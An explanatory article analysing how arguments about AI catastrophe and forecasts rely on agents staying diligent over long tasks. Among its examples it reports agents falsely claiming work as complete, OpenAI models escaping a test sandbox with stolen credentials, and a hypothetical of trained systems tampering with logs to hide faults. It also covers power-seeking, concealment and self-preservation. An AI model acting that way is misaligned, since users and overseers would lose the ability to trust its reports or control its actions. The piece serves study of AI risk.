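# Sustained diligence over long tasks as a premise in AI risk arguments

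## What the premise says, and the four claims inside it

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and many forecasts of what AI will soon do, rely on the diligence premise. This is the assumption that an AI system with a long-term aim works at it persistently and reliably, keeps the same aim throughout and does not fake completion. The arguments depend on it because a plan that takes months fails if whoever carries it out quits in the first week.

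The premise is about agents, which are AI models that act in a loop, using tools such as a file editor and seeing the results, until they stop or something stops them. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and rules for continuing or stopping. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concluded that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. The premise is therefore a claim about the model and harness together.

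Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Fortune about a job on which the premise failed. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that a user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check 80 files one by one, report any problems and repair those it could. The agent reported all 80 done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11. The story reached print third-hand, and one anecdote cannot show how common the behaviour is. But it does show that the premise combines several claims that can fail separately.

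| Claim | Definition | In the 80-file case |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The tendency to keep working until a task is done | Failed: the agent stopped with 69 files unopened |
| Reliability | The probability that an agent completes a task of a given kind and length correctly | Failed on the job as a whole; the quality of the work on the 11 opened files is unknown |
| Goal stability | Pursuing the same aim at the end of a long task as at the start | Unclear: the agent may have slid from reviewing files to producing something that looked like a review |
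| Honest completion | Reporting work as done only when it is done | Failed: the agent claimed 80 files |

Persistence is easy to confuse with skill at the work. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. They split what agents gain from extra time into the share of runs still working and the progress of those runs. The two models that stopped earliest gained the fewest points per unit of allotted time but the most per unit of time spent working.

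Reliability has a wider meaning in engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and the severity of the consequences. The narrower definition in the table is a single probability, so it leaves out how bad a failure is. Two agents that each fail one time in ten get the same score, even if one fails by stopping without doing damage and the other by wiping a database.

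Goal drift is the failure of goal stability. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. A drifting agent can still work hard, but on the wrong thing.

Honest completion means that the agent's report matches the state of the work, regardless of motive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database job that required the same indexes on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete". But its code exited before ensuring the indexes whenever a key already spanned several columns, so the announcement was false whether or not the model was lying.

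### What a time horizon measures

Most discussion of long tasks relies on one number, the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human expert working time, that METR predicts an agent will complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times. They then run the agent six times on each task and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

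P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the probability is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/k), so if k were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

The time horizon measures how much serial human labour an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the agent runs. One of the original paper's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), listed confusing the two first among the common mistakes, and noted that agents usually finish much faster than people do. A long run is also weak evidence about the time horizon. According to Nolan, the investor Matt Shumer described an agent that worked on its own for more than an hour, deleting almost all the files on his Mac, before he stopped it.

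Many short tasks don't add up to a long one either. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. By that standard, the 80-file job was probably not long. If the files could be reviewed separately, it was a short task done 80 times, and an agent with a time horizon of many hours could still abandon it at file 11.

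The time horizon also mixes persistence with reliability. A review on the blog emptysqua.re points out that METR's human testers could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, whereas the models in the original study had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. An agent that hands in a half-finished job early therefore gets the same mark as one that works to the end and makes a mistake.

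A 50% success rate across tasks can hide large differences between them. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have changed nothing on two-thirds of those tasks. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's latest measurements, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),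 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, cover tasks far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on the open-ended tasks where the work calls for judgment.

### Intelligence, goals and coherent preferences

A very capable system can lack diligence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models on stacking simulated blocks into towers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but when the same step came at the end of a larger planning task, they did no better than models that were worse at building on its own.

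The premise also does not require an AI system to have goals in any deep sense, so it can be assessed without a reliable way to attribute goals to such systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that no established method for doing so exists. An agent that keeps carrying out a user's instruction for a month satisfies the premise whatever is going on inside it, and a system could have a goal of its own but pursue it half-heartedly. An agent may also be serving two aims at once, which makes its diligence harder to judge. Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, and noted that developers may also have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly. Skipping 69 files would look like diligence if measured against the aim of finishing promptly.

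Coherence of preferences is a third matter. In decision theory, an agent has incoherent preferences if they run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with coherent preferences could still prefer opening 11 files and claiming to have opened 80 over opening all 80, and it would then quit early every time. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" to mean that actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan, which is close to goal stability.

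### Cannot finish, or does not try to

Suppose two agents stop at file 11, one because it could not handle the rest, perhaps having lost track of the list, and the other even though it could have continued. Their output looks identical, but a forecaster should treat them differently. A developer might fix the second agent by changing its instructions or using a harness that prevents it from stopping, while fixing the first may require a better model.

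Everitt and colleagues built a measure around this difference. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the agent's abilities − random performance)

so that 1 means the agent used everything it had and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak agent can score 1 by doing its limited best. To estimate performance with full use of the agent's abilities, the researchers tested each component skill alone and simulated how well an agent with those skills would do on the whole task.

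In one task the agent had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, and could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, averaging 16 readings reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, but took only one. The growing length of the text in front of the model did not explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of using its full abilities. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are long out of date, but the method still works as a test.

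For the 80 files, the test would be to give the agent file 12 by itself. If the agent reviews it properly, an inability to review files cannot explain why the agent skipped it, though an inability to manage a list of 80 still might. Everitt and colleagues concede more generally that bad planning can be mistaken for lack of effort unless the agent understands how the parts fit together.

In a different check, Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point and were still going. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, so many of the agents that stopped could evidently have done more.

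Removing an outside limit can also separate the two. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the harness normally cut agents off when they used up a budget of tokens, the units of text that models process. With the cut-off disabled, some agents improved substantially, so the budget had been limiting them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its task complete early in the run, with tokens left in its budget.

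The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, however. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from deliberately incomplete work. Under an ordinary controller, they stopped prematurely and claimed without support to have finished in 40 of 66 runs. When a rule required evidence for stopping, they did so in none. But across runs started from either complete or incomplete work, properly supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132. Most of the premature stops were not replaced by finished work, which suggests that many of those agents could not have finished within their budget anyway.

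### Hard cases

Persistence matters to a risk argument only when it brings the agent closer to its goal. An agent that retries the same broken fix forever is persistent by the bare definition, but it isn't reliable. Everitt and colleagues saw this on a small scale when weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, so a high number of measurements could reflect either effort or a loop. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user reports of agent failures and found that 15.4% concerned agents that kept running without meaningful progress, while 4.5% concerned agents that stopped too soon. The ratio is weak evidence of how often each failure happens, because people chose which complaints to post, and a runaway agent runs up a bill, which gives users more reason to complain.

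An agent can also be right to stop. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal: it has achieved the goal, knows it to be impossible, or no longer has a reason for it. An agent that recognises a task as impossible, stops and says so still meets all four parts of the premise. If it wrongly judges a solvable task impossible, it has made an error of judgment, which counts against reliability. Current agents have trouble recognising when to stop and saying so. *BAGEN* (2026) found that in failed attempts at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes claimed to have finished impossible tasks, including a change to code that did not exist.

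An agent that breaks a rule to reach its target may still be persistent, so evidence that agents cut corners is not automatically evidence that they give up. During an internal test called ExploitGym, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, one had inferred that the answers to the test might be there. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also speaking to Fortune, classed both such conduct and "laziness" as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The four claims distinguish the two. The agent with 80 files did too little work, while the ExploitGym models did a great deal of it, in pursuit of the score instead of the skill under test. Those models were persistent,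 but they failed on reliability because a correct solution keeps to the rules.

Some agents restart each day from notes that the harness saved. Their persistence is a property of the whole system, and their goal stability depends on the notes. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. An agent that can attend to only a little text at once can still carry out a long project if its notes preserve the aim and the true state of the work, but a task wrongly marked "done" in the notes will mislead every later session. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic traced part of this apparent laziness to a bug in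 the harness that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model carried on working "increasingly without memory of why".

The premise cannot require unbroken activity, because an employee who works eight hours, sleeps and returns to the same project the next morning still counts as diligent. It cannot require perfection either, if people are the standard, since some of METR's testers gave up despite extra pay for speed or success. But employees stay diligent partly because of other people, such as a manager who asks how the project is going and notices when it stalls. METR's tasks include no such exchanges, and the METR co-author acknowledged that a three-year time horizon could mean doing a three-year project either with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone. An AI system pursuing an aim its developers would oppose would have to work entirely alone.

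## Where risk arguments rely on the premise

Diligence is rarely a stated premise in arguments about AI risk. It is usually implied by a definition or an example, so finding it requires examining each argument step by step. Most of the debate concerns three arguments: that AI systems will seek power over people, that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement, and that agents will soon complete tasks that take people months or years.

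### Power-seeking, premise by premise

The most detailed version of the power-seeking argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gave them short names:

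- Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do.
- Incentives: companies, governments and others have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
- Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
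- Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
- Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- Catastrophe: that loss drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could have had.

Carlsmith deliberately uses a weak definition of planning. A system qualifies if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives" using a model of the world. Carlsmith does not assume that the objectives are long-term or "constant across circumstances", or that the planning is "ongoing". MuZero, a program that plans moves in chess, Go and video games, qualifies even though it plans for nothing beyond the game. The possibility premise therefore requires systems reliable enough to automate work such as hacking or scientific research almost fully, but they need to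 persist only for as long as that work takes, and their goals can change from one job to the next.

The background picture in these arguments assumes more diligence. In a footnote comparing brains with computers, Carlsmith lists limits that artificial systems need not share, including "tiring after hours, degrading after decades". That is true of the hardware, but an agent can still stop before its task is finished. Claude Code, for example, opened 11 of 80 files and reported the job done.

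The incentives premise depends on people wanting to automate long tasks. Carlsmith's examples are creating and selling profitable products, running scientific experiments, and achieving political or military goals, all of which can take people months or years. But Carlsmith also describes how a company could automate a chief executive's planning without any single diligent system. One model predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into sub-tasks. The combined system pursues the company's earnings even though none of its parts does. The persistence and the stable goal are then properties of the combined system, and the company can rerun any part that stops early.

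Reliability also affects which systems people deploy. Carlsmith doesn't expect anyone to knowingly deploy an obviously useless system, so the worrying ones are those that work well enough to be tempting to deploy. An agent that visibly abandons every job would not be tempting, but one that writes convincing reports of work it never did might be, at least for a while.

Long-term aims enter the argument at the claim that alignment is difficult. To get past testers, a misaligned system may have to behave well now for the sake of what it could do after deployment, and Carlsmith expects this of systems with "suitably long-term objectives". Some might go on behaving well long after deployment because open power-seeking was not yet worth the risk. This may require less diligence than it seems to, because a model whose training has left it disposed to seize power whenever a safe opportunity appears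 does not have to remember a plan between conversations. It can reach the same conclusion afresh each time, provided the disposition lasts. Some failures involve no deception. For example, a system could behave well throughout testing and then fail after deployment in a situation its testers never thought of.

Carlsmith considers short-term objectives as a possible safeguard, since a system that needs results soon has less reason to spend effort on gaining power that would only be useful later. Relying on them is problematic because people will want to automate long-term projects, and because training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce long-term aims by default.

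The power-seeking premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems planning towards faulty goals will tend to seek it. One objection is that most people are not very power-hungry. Carlsmith replies that most people won't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This reply shows that power-seeking depends on how much effort it takes to get the power. An agent with little persistence would take power it could get in a few steps, but wouldn't work for a year to get it. How much diligence this premise requires therefore depends on how well people guard what such a system might take.

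Disempowerment is the step that requires the most diligence. Carlsmith lists what a power-seeking system might have to do: improve its own abilities, hide its activities, break into computers, obtain money and processing power, control automated factories, and hire, persuade or threaten people. A single system doing most of this in secret would need all four parts of the diligence premise. But Carlsmith's argument does not require a single system. Many systems could each take a little power without ever coordinating, and together leave humans with almost none. The last premise, catastrophe, is a judgment about the value of the outcome, so it does not depend on diligence.

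### Does a useful goal imply a zealous drive?

Older statements of the argument assumed far more diligence than Carlsmith's does. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. By drives he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The main example in his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. It fights off anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It breaks into computers for processing power and robs banks to pay for chess tutors. It also resists attempts to make it play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

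Persistence and goal stability follow from how Omohundro defines the robot. A system that always takes the action with the highest expected number of wins has no reason to stop early and almost never has a reason to let its goal change. Omohundro accepts that real systems may start out less rational than this, but expects them to repair their irrationalities because doing so would improve their performance. By that reasoning, an agent that noticed its habit of quitting early would fix it. But the repair might itself be a long task, which an agent prone to quitting could also abandon.

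The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its best-known wording. Bostrom wrote that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues that there is a gap in this inference. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A forecast of catastrophe requires the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's objection concerns competing values, but the inference also assumes diligence, because an agent with no scruples about taking power might still not put in the work.

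Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), questions the same step on economic grounds. She reconstructs the case in three parts: superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources. Grace points out that "goal-directed" may change meaning between the first part and the second. Companies want AI systems that get things done, but the danger comes from "a zealous drive to control the universe", and it is unclear that the pressures producing useful behaviour also produce that zeal.

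Grace's alternative to a zealous maximiser is a "pseudo-agent", a machine that pushes towards a goal without always taking the best available route to it. Perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree. She imagines a range from an ordinary thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and development, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Near the thermostat end she places a household robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house dependably without ever looking for a new way to get houses tidied.

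That robot is diligent as the premise defines it. It keeps working, does the job correctly, never changes its aim and has no reason to lie about the dishes. The only thing it doesn't do is search for unexpected means. So an AI system could satisfy all four claims on the tasks people give it and still never seek power. Evidence that agents are becoming more diligent at assigned work is therefore not by itself evidence that they are becoming zealous.

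Grace also doubts that customers will pay for AI systems that pursue goals zealously. She argues that if a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal does great damage, it will also do smaller damage in everyday use, so buyers will prefer something milder. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She is also sceptical that systems will inevitably make themselves more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to rate those two equally, its preferences still form a circle as bad as the original one.

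Part of Grace's picture is out of date. In one of her scenarios, most demand went to systems like the text generator GPT, which transform inputs without trying to bring anything about, but companies now sell agents. And the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during the ExploitGym test found the sort of unexpected route that the household robot would never look for. Still, they did it within one assigned test, which falls far short of wanting control of everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who state the premise openly, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training a system to solve hard problems also trains it to be tenacious. They disagree with Grace about how strongly training pushes in that direction and how much tenacity would be dangerous. Grace regards both as empirical questions that the arguments for goal-directedness do not settle.

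### AI that automates AI research

The argument that AI will speed up its own improvement has four steps: AI systems become able to do the tasks that make up AI research, companies hand those tasks over to them, the resulting work makes the next systems better at research, and each round of improvement comes faster than the one before. Carlsmith distinguishes a single system repeatedly improving itself from a feedback loop spread over many systems, and notes that anyone who expects such a loop to explode rather than peter out has to justify that expectation.

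How much diligence the first two steps need depends on the size of the tasks. If people choose the research questions and agents only write code and run experiments, an agent has to be reliable for a few hours at a time. Someone can restart it if it stops, and drift has little time to build up. But the speed-up then has a ceiling. Suppose agents take over a share s of the work and do it a times faster than people, who do the rest at their old speed. If the parts have to follow one another, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

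1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

If agents did 80% of the work ten times faster, research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than 5 times faster, because people would still do the other 20% at their old pace. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

False reports lower the gain further. If people have to check everything the agents hand in, and checking takes a tenth of the time people used to spend on those tasks, the speed-up falls from 3.6 to about 2.8. Undetected false results would be worse, since researchers would build on them.

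To get past the ceiling, agents have to take over the remaining fifth of the work, which probably includes the longest tasks: deciding what to try next over several months, remembering what has failed and dropping unproductive lines of research. The argument then depends on persistence, goal stability and honest completion as well as reliability. The claim that AI will speed up AI research is therefore fairly safe without the full premise, but the claim that the process will keep accelerating without people depends on it.

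Some limits would apply even to perfectly diligent agents. Carlsmith notes that better AI may also require more computing power, more data and physical experiments that take time. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman add that if performance depends mainly on computing resources, a system cannot improve itself without limit by rewriting its own software.

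Faster research makes disempowerment more likely by leaving less time to learn from early failures and correct them, though it is not itself a takeover and Carlsmith's argument does not depend on it. In a more sinister version, a misaligned system builds its successor to share its own aims. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes such a system, called Agent-4. This version requires goals to stay stable across generations of models as well as within one long task.

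### Extending the time horizon to months and years

*AI 2027* also relied on a forecast of the length of tasks that agents would be able to complete. One of its methods extended METR's trend in time horizons to the point where AI systems could do the work of the best human programmers in AI research. The reasoning is that time horizons have grown exponentially, that they will keep growing at least as fast, and that an agent with a one-month time horizon can do jobs that take a month.

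If the time horizon doubles every d months, it takes d × log₂(H/h) months to grow from h to H. A time horizon of four hours is 5.4 doublings short of a working month (167 hours) and 9 short of a working year (2,000 hours). At seven months per doubling, the long-run pace in METR's original paper, later agents would reach a month in about 3.1 years and a year in 5.2. At four months per doubling, they would take about 1.8 and 3 years.

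The forecast behind *AI 2027* also gave weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, so the time horizon would exceed the length of any task in under six years. This acceleration expresses the diligence premise mathematically. The usual justification is that an agent able to work for a month must already know how to plan, catch its own mistakes and stay on course, so a year-long task adds little difficulty.

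The premise is less obvious in forecasts based on steady doublings of task length. An agent that gives up halfway through one of METR's tests fails it, so the measured trend already includes the effect of quitting. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that agents will keep overcoming whatever stops them on long tasks at the same rate, at lengths nobody has yet tested, but need not assume that they are diligent today. Actual progress could be faster or slower, since, as Fithian found, one doubling can be much harder than another.

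Inferring from test results that an agent could do a job requires further assumptions. METR scores the result of each task, so an agent that falsely announces success still fails, but a customer may believe the announcement. The goal also stays fixed during a test, while a client's needs change over a year, and the agent has to adapt without losing sight of the project's purpose. *AI 2027* acknowledges part of this gap. Its early research agent resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and only the later models run projects by themselves. The scenario therefore predicts that diligence will arrive soon, rather than assuming that it already exists.

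### Is long work where AI has the advantage?

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will have much advantage over people in long-term work. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI system with long-term goals, but say humans would lose control only if a stronger claim also held: "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." Otherwise people could defend themselves with AI systems that have only short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

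In this argument, "long-term" goals are those on the scale of taking over the world, which involve years of planning and large numbers of people. Designing a bridge or writing software to a specification is short-term, even if it takes months, because someone can judge the product when it is finished. No one can tell whether a strategy for the next decade is good until it has been tried. Most of what METR measures is short-term in this sense, so a rising time horizon does not refute the argument.

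They mainly argue that cleverness helps less the further ahead one looks. An elaborate weather model beats a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods both do little better than the historical average. They see the same pattern in Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to running a company, the top jobs would go to people with far higher scores.

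In the discussion under the essay, one reader pointed out a weakness in the comparison with weather. Weather returns to its average, but wealth and technology accumulate, so a small advantage in planning can compound. Another reader objected to the distinction between engineers and strategists because science also depends on long programmes. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

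Diligence is a different kind of advantage from cleverness, and the Swedish scores don't measure it. An AI executive might forecast no better than a person and still outperform one by reading every report, following up every decision and never losing interest. Barak and Edelman's case against the AI executive is therefore weaker than it looks if the diligence premise holds, though if the premise is false, that gives their conclusion further support that they did not use.

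Barak and Edelman make a separate argument about training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. If the reward comes only after H steps and each step carries a probability p of running into a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. With a 1% risk per step, a system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but it gets through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. They therefore expect developers to train systems mostly on short objectives, which would do little to encourage long-term goals. Suppose a system trained to write code that passes tests also gets to write future tests. It could plant a faulty test that lowers its score today but guarantees high scores later. But if training rewards each task separately, it doesn't favour giving up reward on one task to gain more on later ones.

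When they wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely to train agents for coding and research, often with rewards for intermediate steps, so the exponential obstacle has been less severe in practice than the formula suggests. The point about separately rewarded tasks still holds, and it drew the most interesting reply.

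The reply described how training on short tasks could produce long-term tampering. In its example, a company trains an AI system to write software. People could judge the code by reading it, but running it and seeing whether users are happy is a better test, especially once the system is more skilled than its reviewers. Training on those results rewards good code, but also code that hides evidence of problems, for example by altering logs or faking user reports. Weeks later the company discovers some of the tampering, perhaps by talking to users directly, and adds the incidents to the training data as examples of what not to do.

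The new training may teach the system not to tamper, or to tamper only where nobody will find out, even weeks later. In the second case the company has unintentionally lengthened the system's planning horizon, and each later round of discovery and retraining can lengthen it again. The writer compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. Either outcome can also arise from a mixed population of systems. If 95% have short-term goals and tamper carelessly, while 5% have long-term goals and keep clean records, retraining on discovered incidents favours the 5%. The writer's rough guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using similar methods.

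Edelman answered that the story requires companies to ignore a problem that hurts them. He compared a firm using an AI system that tampers to an employer with a dishonest accountant, a risk firms take expensive precautions against, rather than to a polluter, who passes the cost on to others. Another participant replied that the cheap remedy is to train away whatever misconduct is visible, which appears to solve the problem and satisfies everyone until the remaining misconduct is too well hidden to find. They probably disagree mainly about who bears the cost, and how soon.

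The tampering story starts with a failure of honest completion, such as a model falsely reporting that it has checked 80 files. Training would then refine this crude behaviour. So the failure of one part of the diligence premise today can help to produce the other parts later.

### What survives without the premise

The argument that an AI could take over through one long secret plan relies on all four claims. The system must keep working for months or years, because money, computers and allies take time to gather. It must make very few serious mistakes, because one discovery can lead people to shut it down. It must want the same thing at the end as at the start, or the early work serves no purpose. Honest completion here means that the system keeps true records for itself, even though the plan involves lying to people. If one copy reports that it has secured a server it never touched, the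 rest of the plan will rely on a server the system doesn't control.

A risk argument can do without the premise of sustained diligence if the harm could be done quickly. Carlsmith notes that an extremely capable system may need only a short time to do great harm. An agent has little time to drift or lose interest during an attack that lasts an afternoon, though the attack has to work on the first attempt. Anyone who drops the diligence premise for this reason must instead defend the premise that AI systems are far more capable than their human opponents.

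Gradual loss of human influence requires much less sustained diligence from AI systems. Grace gives it as one of the two routes to AI control. In Carlsmith's account, firms could drive this loss because the people still involved in a process slow it down more and more as AI systems get faster, which gives firms a reason to remove them. Each system may work for ten minutes and then stop, because the firm can start the next one and competition keeps pushing the firm in the same direction. The systems do have to be reliable enough on short tasks for firms to prefer them to people. False reports from the systems add to the loss of influence, because managers who cannot tell what their systems have done are already losing control of them.

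| Argument | Persistence | Reliability | Goal stability | Honest completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long secret takeover plan | Needed for months or years | Needed at a very high level | Needed throughout | Needed in the system's own records |
| Takeover within hours | Barely needed | Needed at the first attempt | Barely needed | Needed briefly, among cooperating copies |
| Many systems each seizing some power | Needed where power takes effort to get | Needed on the tasks that got them deployed | Not needed between jobs | Not needed; false reports help them |
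| AI speeds up research that people direct | Needed for hours; people can restart agents | Needed on short tasks | Barely needed | Not essential, but false reports reduce the gain |
| AI research runs away without people | Needed | Needed | Needed, possibly across generations of models | Needed |
| Time horizons reach months or years | Included in the measured trend | Included in the measured trend | Needed for real projects | Needed wherever nobody checks the result |
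| Gradual loss of human influence | Supplied by firms | Needed on short tasks | Supplied by firms and competition | Not needed; false reports add to the problem |

The gradual argument also has gaps. Grace points out that when an AI system does valuable work, the proceeds go to its human owners, so being useful need not give the system any power. Its employers may also distrust it, and people can decline to give it legal rights or positions of authority. She allows that this might change in the long run as the systems become more capable. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because a system that is not trying to keep its power will not resist when people take it back, and that reasoning applies here too. The loss then becomes permanent only if something else stops people from taking power back, such as their dependence on the systems, or competitors who would gain from their restraint.

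## How errors add up over a long task

A plan that takes months leaves room for thousands of mistakes. Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each of them right with probability p. Suppose also that a mistake on one step makes mistakes on the others no more or less likely, and that any mistake ruins the task. As in Barak and Edelman's formula for training on distant rewards, the chances multiply, and the agent completes the whole task with probability

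P = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. This arithmetic supports both sceptics who doubt that an error-prone agent could carry out a long plan and forecasters who expect small gains in accuracy to quickly increase the length of plans agents can complete.

### A constant chance of failure

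Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by measuring length in the time a human expert needs, as METR does. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. If that chance never changes, success on a task of length t is

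P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the length at which success falls to one half. This is the earlier formula in another form. If each step takes an expert m minutes, a task of t minutes has t/m steps, and p^(t/m) halves every time t grows by the same amount. It makes no difference how anyone divides up the work: one 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

Ord used the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task just by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts how much the time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the half-life, or 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at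 the time, METR's figures were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

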